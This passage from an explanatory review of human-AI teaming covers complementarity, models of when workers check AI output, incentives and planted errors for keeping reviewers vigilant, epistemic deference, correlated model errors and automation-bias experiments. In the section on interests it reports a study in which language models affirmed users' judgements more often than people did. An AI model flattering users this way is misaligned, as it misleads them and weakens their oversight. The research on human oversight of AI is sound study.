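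These records can be hard to get. For example, a bank that refuses an applicant never learns whether that applicant would have repaid. The records are still needed when a computer assigns each case to the person or the AI. According to *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026), such a system must itself be calibrated well enough to identify where each of them predicts better. Where data exist, they help. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), people and AI systems jointly produced short lists of possible answers, using thresholds that an algorithm learned from data, and these lists were better than those of either party alone.

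### Choosing between two answers

A person who accepts or rejects AI advice is choosing between two answers. In *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario (2026) proved that this kind of choice cannot achieve complementarity, no matter how well the person chooses. Yet a bank that lends only when the officer's and the AI's predictions are both above 0.5 always gives one of their two answers, and it scores 84%, while the officer and the AI each score 82% alone.

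Both results are correct because they define complementarity differently. It usually means that the pair's average performance beats the better of the two individual averages. Ferrario instead compares the pair with an imaginary selector who knows the outcomes and picks the better prediction in every case. In the loan example, the officer and the AI agree on about 80% of applicants and are right about nine tenths of those. When they disagree, one of them must be right, so the selector's accuracy is 0.72 + 0.20 = 92%. A person choosing between the two predictions cannot pick one with a smaller error than the better of the two, so the person can at most tie with the selector.

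To beat the selector, the pair has to produce an answer that neither member gave. This is possible when the answer is a quantity such as a price. If the officer values a €300,000 house at €280,000 and the AI values it at €320,000, their average is exactly right. It is harder when the answer is the probability of a yes-or-no event, because one of the two probabilities will always be closer to the outcome than anything between them. This is the higher one if the event happens and the lower one if it doesn't. Ferrario shows that no rule whose output stays between the two probabilities can beat the selector under the usual ways of scoring such forecasts. This limit does not apply to a rule that can go beyond both, for example by combining two predictions of 0.8 into 0.9.

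Ferrario considers both definitions legitimate and recommends the stricter one for settings such as diagnosis, where a good average can hide cases in which the pair ignored a better available answer. But a hospital or bank deciding whether to use a pair is choosing between the pair, the person alone and the AI alone, since nobody can employ a selector who knows the outcomes. In the loan example, even someone who could tell all four types apart could do no better than 84%. The selector scores eight points higher because it knows which type A and type C applicants happened to repay. The ordinary definition is therefore more useful for most decisions, and by that definition choosing well between two answers can achieve complementarity.

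### When checking is worth the effort

The models so far take the person's opinion as given, but people decide how much effort to put into forming it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI, and how carefully to check the AI's output. The worker is rational, has no automation bias and knows exactly how accurate the AI is.

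The probability that the task succeeds is

success = (1 − d) × w + d × a + d × (1 − a) × φ(s) × w

Here d is the probability that the worker delegates, w is the worker's accuracy, a is the AI's accuracy and s is the checking effort, from 0 to 1. The detection function φ(s) gives the share of the AI's errors that the worker catches at effort s. The three terms cover a task done correctly by hand, a correct AI answer, and a wrong AI answer that the worker catches and redoes correctly.

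The cost to the worker is

cost = (1 − d) × H + d × [A + V(s) + (1 − a) × φ(s) × H]

H is the cost of doing the task by hand, A is the cost of running the AI, and V(s) is the cost of checking. The last term is the cost of redoing the task after catching an error.

In their main example, Huang and colleagues use the detection function φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where s is checking effort and α is the worker's checking ability. A worker with an ability of 1 who checks with full effort (s = 1) catches two thirds of the errors. The worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. Running the AI subtracts nothing from the worker's payoff, checking subtracts s, and doing the task by hand subtracts 5 × (1 − efficiency), or 2.5 for a worker with an efficiency of 0.5.

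This worker can expect 2.0 from doing the task by hand (0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5) and 3.1 from delegating it without checking (0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6). So the worker delegates, even though the AI is less accurate.

Whether the worker also checks depends on ability, α. The difference between success and failure is worth 14, so catching an error is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8 after the cost of redoing the task. Since 35% of the AI's answers are wrong, catching all of them would be worth 0.35 × 8 = 2.8 per task. The first bit of effort raises the detection rate by 2α per unit and costs 1 per unit, so it is worthwhile only if 2.8 × 2α > 1, or α is above about 0.18. Below that, the worker accepts every AI answer, and success falls from 75% to 65%.

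A worker with an ability of 1 does best with an effort of about 0.68, which catches about 58% of the AI's errors and raises the success rate to about 80%. But a worker with an ability of 0.3 catches only 23% of the errors and has a success rate of 71%, still lower than when working by hand. Checking makes up for the AI's lower accuracy only when ability is above about 0.47. A manager who saw workers checking therefore could not conclude that the AI was helping.

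The employer has more at stake. In the example, it gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure, and bears 30% of the worker's costs. Its expected value is 6.75 per task when the worker does the task by hand, 4.9 when the worker delegates without checking, and about 8.5 when a worker with an ability of 1 delegates and checks.

A more accurate AI gives the worker less reason to check. For the worker with an ability of 1 and an efficiency of 0.5, the model gives these results:

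| AI accuracy | Share of AI errors caught | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 58% | 80% |
| 80% | 44% | 87% |
| 90% | 21% | 92% |
| 95% | 0% | 95% |

The worker stops checking entirely once the AI's accuracy passes about 94%. Success still rises with each row of the table, so the decline in checking is not by itself a sign that something has gone wrong. But the employer has more at stake and would want some checking until the AI was about 99% accurate. Between 94% and 99%, the worker sensibly skips checks that the employer would want.

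A better AI can also make results worse. In one example, a worker has an efficiency of 0.8, a cost of 1 for doing the task by hand, and a checking ability of only 0.1. When the AI is 65% accurate, the worker's payoff is 3.5 from working by hand and 3.1 from delegating. When the AI improves to 70%, the payoff from delegating rises to 3.8, so the worker delegates without checking, and success drops from 75% to 70%. The change is sudden because the worker's payoff is linear in d, the amount delegated, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. When Huang and colleagues added an extra cost for heavy delegation, some workers delegated only part of the work and the switch became smoother, but unchecked delegation still harmed the employer in some cases.

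They also examined remedies. If the employer can observe checking and pays 0.2 per unit of effort, the minimum ability at which the worker with an efficiency of 0.5 checks falls from 0.18 to 0.14. Correcting workers' beliefs about the AI can also help, because the minimum rises to 0.21 if a worker thinks the AI is 70% accurate when it is really 65%.

Huang and colleagues chose these values to make the effects visible, so the thresholds are not estimates for any real job. They also fit the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays, counting a reading as correct only if all 14 findings matched the experts'. The clinician was right on 44.7% of the X-rays alone and 39.5% with the AI. The AI alone was right on 36.8%, and the implied detection rate was 9%. They present this fit as an illustration, not a test of the model.

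To fit the data, they excluded cases in which the clinician had overruled a correct AI answer, because workers in the model never do that. This omission matters most when the AI is accurate. Suppose the worker in the table wrongly rejected one in ten of the AI's correct answers and redid those tasks with 75% accuracy. With a 90% accurate AI, these rejections would lower the success rate by 2.3 percentage points, while catching errors would raise it by only 1.6, so checking would lower the success rate overall. The model also leaves out learning and skill loss.

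### Paying people to stay vigilant

An employer might try paying people to stay vigilant. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton business school, showed that the pay needed rises sharply as the AI's errors become rarer. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, as Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains.

Suppose checking an item takes a reviewer €1 worth of effort and always reveals any error, and the employer pays for each correct result. The check increases the reviewer's pay only when the AI was wrong. If the AI is wrong on 10% of items, the employer has to pay at least €10 per correct result to make checking worthwhile. At 1% it has to pay €100, and at 0.1% it has to pay €1,000. Nearly all of this money goes to reviewers for results that would have been correct anyway. In Huang and colleagues' model, the reward needed to make checking worthwhile also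 rises as the AI becomes more accurate. With a 99% accurate AI, the difference between success and failure would have to be worth 70 to the worker, instead of 14, before any checking was worthwhile. With a 99.9% accurate AI, it would have to be worth 670.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, the expected payment must grow at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More complicated schemes that depend only on accuracy have the same problem, though the proven minimum then grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. Random spot checks do not help either, because the AI is right on nearly all the checked items. The model does not allow fines. An employer who could charge a reviewer €1,000 for a missed error could in theory keep ordinary pay low, but few people would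 accept such a contract.

Yin and colleagues' solution is for the employer to plant wrong AI answers in a small share of tasks and pay reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. Suppose 5% of tasks contain a planted error and the bonus is €10. In the paper's simplest example, the reviewer then chooses an effort of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and catches half of the AI's real errors, however rare they are. The bonuses cost the employer an average of €0.25 per task. This works only if reviewers cannot tell which tasks contain planted errors. The paper suggests creating these errors by altering the AI's output or reusing its past mistakes. In a hospital, reusing past mistakes would be safer because it would not put a false reading into a current patient's file. Planted errors also let an organisation measure its reviewers' detection rate.

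Employers may prefer to avoid the cost. Wharton suggests that a rational manager might instead delay using the better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, had already found that an organisation that wants its staff to make an effort may invest less in AI reliability. In the model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people also make less effort as the AI improves, and a better AI can lead to worse joint results. Wharton's most practical suggestion is to use AI that is predictably strong on some tasks and predictably weak on others, so that reviewers know where to look.

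All of these models treat vigilance as something people supply for a reward. They leave out professional pride, fear of harming a patient and curiosity, any of which could keep people checking for less money. They also leave out the limits on attention that Bainbridge described, which higher pay would not remove.

### More work than reviewers have time for

Even skilled and motivated reviewers have limited time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses this limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review, L is the time needed to review one item properly, and C is the reviewers' total time. If V × L is larger than C, some items go unreviewed or each gets less attention. As evidence that time matters, Naito cites research on patent examiners. It found that after promotions that reduced their time per application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, which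 were less valid on average.

Naito's main result is that a workload growing by a fixed percentage each year eventually exceeds review capacity that grows by a fixed amount each year, however much slack there was at first. If the workload grows 30% a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by ln 2 / ln 1.3 = 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the workload by 95% delays it by 11.4 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% nearly doubles the time remaining. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much material enters review, using features that a clerk can count, such as the number of claims in a patent application.

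The argument applies only where errors are very harmful, no mechanical check can establish correctness, a person or organisation is accountable for errors, and anyone can submit material. Patent offices, courts and scientific journals meet these conditions. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Breast screening does not meet the conditions, because the number of mammograms depends on how many women the programme invites. Formal proofs do not meet them either, because a computer can check them.

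The formula is a hypothesis that Naito has not calibrated against data, and the conclusion depends on capacity growing more slowly than the workload. If reviewers' tools improved by more than 30% a year, capacity would keep up. Naito objects that when the improvement comes from AI that does part of the reviewing, someone accountable has to check that AI as well. The extra time this takes depends on what the AI reports. If the AI finds an earlier patent, an examiner can quickly confirm it, but confirming a report that none exists takes longer.

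## Arguments about relying on a partner one cannot check

Models of checking effort assume that a person can find the AI's errors with enough effort. For some decisions, though, a person has no way to tell beforehand whether the answer is right. Many people still call the person and the AI partners in such cases. Whether they are partners depends on what a partnership requires, and on when it is reasonable to rely on someone whose work one cannot check. Philosophers were debating the second question long before AI systems gave advice.

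### The ideal of partnership

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, compared people and computers to the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which need each other. He recorded his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparation, such as finding information and plotting graphs. Computers could take over this work, while people would "set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria, and perform the evaluations". He wanted the computer to be like "a colleague whose competence supplements your own", and hoped it would reveal flaws in a person's reasoning.

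Licklider regarded some large control systems, in which people mainly did what engineers had been unable to automate, as failed attempts at full automation rather than partnerships. Bainbridge's plant operators, who watched an automatic system and took over when it broke down, fit that description better than they fit his idea of a partnership. Licklider also expected the partnership between people and machines to be temporary, because machines might eventually outdo the brain at most tasks. He guessed that it would last 15 years, but added that it could be 10 or 500.

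In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a medical version of the ideal, in which they set up GPT-4 as a collaborator. Seventy physicians worked through written cases. The system made its own diagnoses, compared them with the physician's and critiqued both. Average scores were 85% for physicians who saw the AI's analysis first, 82% for those who gave their own first and 75% for those with only conventional resources. When physicians went first, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis, and fell in 12.

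One assumption behind the ideal is that the partners have different strengths, since otherwise one of them is redundant. Banks (2026) points out in *Humans-around-the-loop* that research on human-AI collaboration typically assumes this. Licklider expected computers to be clearly secondary in diagnosis, but in the trial by Everett and colleagues the AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the average for physicians who used it.

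The partners also have to be able to correct each other, so the person needs reasons they can question. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) calls this epistemic access, "the user's practical ability to inspect, interpret, and contest the basis" of an output. Finally, partners usually share responsibility. An AI system cannot lose its licence or compensate a patient, so responsibility falls on the hospital, the company that sells the system and the physician, who may be held responsible even for an answer they could not check.

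### When it is rational to defer

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that people can have good reasons to believe something without having any evidence for it. Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never examined the studies, but they have good reasons to believe that experts have good reasons for the claim. This can be enough even if they could not do the research themselves, judge its quality or understand it. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

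Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then analysed it. Many of the authors would not know how the team arrived at a given number. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or the knowledge belongs to the group rather than to any one member.

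This defence of trust is harder to apply to AI. Hardwig holds that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. Someone on the physics team could explain each number. When a program recommends recalling a woman after a mammogram, its developers may be able to show that it is usually right, but perhaps nobody can say what in her images led to the recommendation.

The argument also implies that a person with the final say would seldom have good grounds for overruling an AI system that is the better expert. Hardwig says a layperson may refuse to defer if the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Otherwise, the expert decides whether the layperson's objection is any good. A radiologist is not a layperson, but the problem grows as the program becomes more expert than the radiologist.

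### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought that people can do better than trust experts blindly. He listed five kinds of evidence a novice could use to choose between two experts who disagree: their arguments, their interests, their track records, agreement from other experts, and appraisals by others. A person working with AI often has only one adviser, but needs the same kinds of evidence to decide whether to accept its answer.

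Much of an expert's argument consists of claims that only other experts can assess. A novice listening to two disagreeing experts can still notice that one answers every objection and the other answers none, which Goldman considers a reasonable sign of greater expertise. Quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign, because a witness can be coached to give them.

Fluency is an even weaker sign of accuracy with a language model, which can write a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that plausible language can take the place of evaluation, and argues that generative systems have no internal means of testing their claims. The second claim is too sweeping for systems that can run code or submit a proof to a checker. But someone who reads only the polished text cannot tell whether the system ran any such test.

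A novice can at least check a model's answers for contradictions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both is wrong about one, and a novice can see this without knowing which. But a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent, so this check misses the error.

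**Agreement among experts.** Goldman used probability theory to show when a second opinion adds anything. Suppose experts X and Y both accept a claim. Y's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

P(Y accepts it, given that X does and it is true) / P(Y accepts it, given that X does and it is false)

If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities are 1 and the agreement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if Y follows X only 80% of the time, as long as Y is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right.

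AI models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. Some wrong options are probably tempting to anyone, so a shared training history may not explain the whole difference. The errors of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies.

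Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the shares are 10% and 5% and the errors are unrelated, both models accept 0.5% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.25, about the level measured between models' written verdicts, both accept 2.1%.

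Putting these numbers into Goldman's ratio shows how much the second model's agreement raises the odds that a claim is true. Suppose the second model accepts 95% of the true claims that the first accepts. If their errors are unrelated, it also accepts 5% of the false ones, so its agreement multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, it accepts about 21% of the false ones, and its agreement multiplies the odds by only about 4.5. That is still useful, but much less than a user who assumed the models were independent would expect.

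Asking more models, or models from different companies, helps less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models made such similar errors that the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed, so error rates would probably be lower on clearer questions. But by a rough estimate, panels of ten people were equivalent to four to six independent votes on the same material.

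Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, compared with about seven expected from the correlations between pairs of models. This limits what one can gain by choosing among the models' answers, but it is weaker evidence about agreement among them, because models can fail the same problem with different wrong answers.

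A person's own opinion can influence the AI's too. In a sample of 58 cases from the physicians' trial, Everett and colleagues compared the AI's supposedly independent diagnoses with the physician's. The AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician went first, but in only 3% when the AI went first. A physician who took the overlap as confirmation would partly have been counting their own opinion twice.

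**Evaluation by others.** Patients trust doctors partly because other doctors trained and examined them. Test scores and regulatory approval play a similar role for AI systems. But developers often use one model to grade another, and Kim and colleagues found that the grading model overrates models less accurate than itself because it marks shared errors as correct. It also underrates more accurate models because it marks their right answers as wrong on questions it gets wrong itself. Evaluation by AI is therefore least informative for a new model that is more accurate than the models grading it.

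**Interests.** Goldman cites a review of cancer drug studies in which 38% of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An AI system earns no salary, but the company that sells it has an interest in good results and satisfied users. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users trusted those models more. Users have difficulty noticing this bias because it favours their own views. It also works against Licklider's hope that the computer would find flaws in a person's reasoning.

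Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the best evidence a novice has. A novice cannot calculate whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether the astronomers' prediction was right. After enough such successes, a novice has good reason to trust astronomers without understanding their methods.

Researchers can build better track records for AI than for people, because they can run a model on hundreds of cases with known answers. Chen's experiments cost about $270. But a track record applies only to the model that was tested and to similar cases. A company can replace a model and keep the product's name. The cases can also change while the model stays the same, as they did for the mammogram readers in Alberdi's experiment. And some outcomes are never known, such as whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a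 loan.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman and casts doubt on whether novices can reliably reach a better justified judgement when experts conflict. With AI, a track record on recent, similar cases still seems the strongest of the five kinds of evidence. It helps a person judge how far to trust the system in general, but not whether a particular answer is wrong.

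### When the partnership fails

Goldman's test for a second opinion also applies to the person reviewing an AI's work. The reviewer's approval adds evidence that an answer is right only if they are more likely to approve right answers than wrong ones. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer approves 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. The approved answers are then right 90.5% of the time, barely more often than the AI's answers were before review.

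To do better, a reviewer needs some way of telling right answers from wrong ones, and the ability to act on it. Four conditions get in the way:

1. There is no certificate. Nothing that comes with the answer makes it quick to check.
2. There is no feedback on outcomes. The reviewer never learns which earlier answers were wrong, and so cannot learn where the AI is weak.
3. The human and the AI share errors. The cases that mislead the AI also mislead the reviewer.
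4. The reviewer has no power or time to refuse. They may notice an error and still be unable to stop it.

A certificate can be enough without feedback or an independent opinion. For example, someone can check a program's route through a maze by tracing it, without knowing how often the program draws good routes. When there is no certificate, a bank can use records of outcomes to learn which kinds of applicant the AI misjudges. An independent opinion can at least alert a reviewer to a possible mistake, but without records the reviewer may not know which of the two opinions to follow.

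The partnership therefore fails as a safeguard when the reviewer has no certificate, no feedback and no independent judgement, or when they cannot refuse. For example, a bank cannot count on a loan officer to catch the AI's errors if the officer reads the same file as the AI, makes the same mistakes and never hears what became of the applicants. The officer may still be useful for explaining decisions or treating applicants kindly. If the officer also has a quota that leaves one minute per file, better information would not help much.

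### Replies to the objection

One reply is that people depend on experts they cannot check all the time. Hardwig shows that this can be rational, and it would be odd to demand more of an AI system than of a doctor. The reply works best for settled knowledge, where many other people could have exposed an error. Hardwig thought that bias among experts mattered less to their peers, because they would detect it. An AI's judgement about a loan applicant, seen by only one loan officer, has had no such scrutiny. The reply is also an argument for deferring to the AI, which is different from overseeing it.

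Another reply is that trust in AI depends on reliable results and does not necessarily require transparency, an argument by Durán and Jongsma that Lange (2025) reports in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. One could go further and say that people should replace their own reasons with the AI's answer whenever the AI reliably outperforms them, since mixing in their own less accurate opinions would make the result worse.

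Lange rejects this stronger view. He thinks people should normally defer to a demonstrably superior system but treat its answer as one reason among others. They should withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The case lies outside the area in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
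- The user has evidence that the system probably did not consider.

Peng and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem partly supports the stronger view. If a loan officer knows only the two predictions, switching between them can do worse than always following either one. But an officer who has just learned that the applicant lost their job knows something that neither prediction reflects, and Lange is right that they should use it. Users may not recognise such situations, though, if they don't know what the system was tested on or what information it used. Lange concedes that few current systems would easily meet the requirements for this kind of deference.

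Reliability is a good enough reason to rely on an AI when the track record covers the same model and similar cases, somebody has checked the outcomes, and the remaining errors are tolerable. But it may then be an equally good reason to let the AI decide alone. The arrangement is a partnership only if the person also contributes something, such as new information about the case.

The third reply is that institutions can do the checking. For the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, some people examined the statement, while others compiled the code or wrote independent checkers. They resemble the group Hardwig describes, which knows something no single member does. A hospital can compare thousands of AI recommendations with later biopsies, which no radiologist could do during a shift.

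Banks argues that oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use AI, and between them and its developers and the people their decisions affect. On this view, radiologists maintain the expertise they need to oversee the AI by discussing difficult scans with one another. Banks worries that confident AI output will discourage them from asking colleagues for advice. The opinion piece does not measure this effect, but it identifies a possible harm that a study of one person using AI alone would miss.

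Institutional checking works where outcomes eventually become known and someone has the authority to change or withdraw the system. It works less well if the institution checks one model with another that makes the same errors. An institution that never learns the outcomes is no better informed than its staff. Even a good review usually finds errors only after the decisions have taken effect. It can protect later patients, but the radiologist still has to decide about the current one without knowing whether the program is right.

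## Experiments on following and ignoring AI advice

To learn how people decide when they cannot tell whether an AI is right, researchers give them advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong. The researchers know which recommendations are false, so they can score every decision. They also need to know what each person would have decided without the advice, but many experiments don't establish this well.

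### Telling reliance from agreement

Suppose a program recommends recalling a woman after a mammogram, and the radiologist recalls her. The radiologist may have followed the program, or may have seen the tumour and would have recalled her anyway. To separate the two, researchers can ask for an answer before the person sees the advice. As von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) explain in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, a first answer reveals reliance only when it differs from the advice. For a yes-or-no question, that leaves four outcomes:

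| First answer | AI advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the AI's answer | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the AI's answer | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Underreliance |

Researchers can turn these outcomes into two scores. The first is how often people keep a right answer when the AI is wrong, and the second is how often they give up a wrong answer when the AI is right. Someone who always follows the AI scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, and a perfect judge of advice scores 1 on both. Neither score counts cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. If a radiologist and a program both miss a tumour, the scores do not change, although the patient is no better off than if the radiologist had spotted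 the tumour and then followed the program's wrong advice.

Asking for a first answer may also change what people do next. Someone who has already given an answer may defend it, or may have looked at the case more carefully than usual. Researchers can avoid this by having people judge the same cases twice, some weeks apart, or by comparing them with a separate group that gets no advice. But people sometimes change their answers between sessions for no particular reason, and the two groups may differ in skill.

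*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* illustrates why the comparison with unaided readings matters. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, on 20 brain scans, once with an AI program's marks and once without. Where the program raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with the program and 19 of 30 without it. The program therefore accounts for a net change of 12 readings, not all 23 in which they were suspicious, because they were already suspicious in 11 without it. Among moderately experienced readers, the number of unremarkable readings fell from 18 to 14 with the program, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Nine readers are too few to conclude much about the effect of experience.

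### The average result

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, before most of today's language models. On average, the pair did worse than the better of its two members, by 0.23 standard deviations. Pairs fell short in tasks where people made decisions, and did better when people created something, such as a text. When people alone were better than the AI alone, working with the AI improved their results, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone, possibly because people who are good at a task are also good at judging which of the AI's answers to accept.

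A later essay in the medical journal JAMA, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best in Medical Care?*, makes a similar claim about medicine. According to Medical Economics, the essay argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together.

People who follow wrong advice and people who ignore right advice can end up with the same score, so a pooled average does not show why human-AI pairs underperform.

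### Wrong grades on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, describes the best-known experiment on following wrong advice. The main test used 40 invented AI suggestions, 12 of which were wrong. A 2023 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, gives the size of each group.

| Readers | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
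|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers, who had practised for more than 15 years on average, still got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong. Experience mattered most when the suggested grade was too high. Inexperienced readers averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of how far readers followed such suggestions, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers.

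Even when the AI suggested the right grade, readers in every group chose a different one about a fifth of the time (middle column). The same readers relied too much on some suggestions and too little on others.

These figures compare accuracy after right suggestions with accuracy after wrong ones, not with accuracy without suggestions. The gap of 60 percentage points for inexperienced readers therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If these readers would have graded 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. If they would have graded only 40% correctly, right suggestions raised it by 40 points and wrong ones lowered it by 20.

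*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Alberdi and colleagues had found a similar drop with older software, but they compared two groups of readers who might have differed in skill. In the eye-tracking study, the same readers worked with and without AI, so a difference in skill between groups can't explain the drop. However, the study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test set.

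### Physicians with AI training

Radiologists in these studies may not have known how often AI makes mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

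Three physicians scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group an answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with planted errors.

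These averages cover all six cases, and only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the second group must have scored about 23 points lower on the other three, so training did not fully protect them from the errors. Training may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. It also had no group without AI, so part of the difference may be due to help that the second group did not get, as with the mammograms.

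### Automation bias or wrong information

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the effect of wrong information, not a bias specific to automation. A physician may also be misled by a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter, which is not automation bias. An experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* provides some evidence for their view. Physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell to a similar extent in both cases.

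To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give physicians identical recommendations, some right and some wrong, randomly labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert, and compare them with a group that received no advice. The difference in accuracy between physicians with no advice and those with wrong advice labeled as human would measure the effect of wrong information. Any further drop in accuracy when the same advice was labeled as AI would be specific to automation.

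Even this would not fully answer the question, because a physician who checks every test result and is still persuaded by wrong advice has over-relied without automation bias. Researchers would also have to record whether physicians opened the test results or looked anything up. An experiment that changes only the label on the advice also leaves out other differences between AI and human advice. For example, a language model's errors may be more persuasive than a colleague's because the model writes more fluently or at greater length.

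A wrong diagnosis is equally bad for the patient whether the mistaken advice came from an AI or a person, but the best way to prevent it depends on whether physicians treat the two differently. If they treat AI much as they treat any credible adviser, warnings about AI in particular may do little, and making advice from any source easier to verify would be more useful.

Part of the disagreement comes from researchers using "automation bias" to mean different things. Skitka used it to mean following an aid when reliable instruments contradicted it. Qazi and colleagues infer it from lower scores after wrong advice. Other researchers count only cases in which a person changes a correct answer because of the advice, and some economists mean giving the AI's information more weight than one's own. A person can therefore show the bias on one measure but not another.

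### Experts who give the AI too little weight

People can also fail to benefit from advice that is usually right. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases and let some of them use GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a median score of 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions or asked the wrong questions, but the trial did not measure which.

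In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) looked much more closely at how experts use a prediction. They gave 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays and varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI program's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The predictions were the program's real output, with no planted errors, and gave probabilities for various conditions. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

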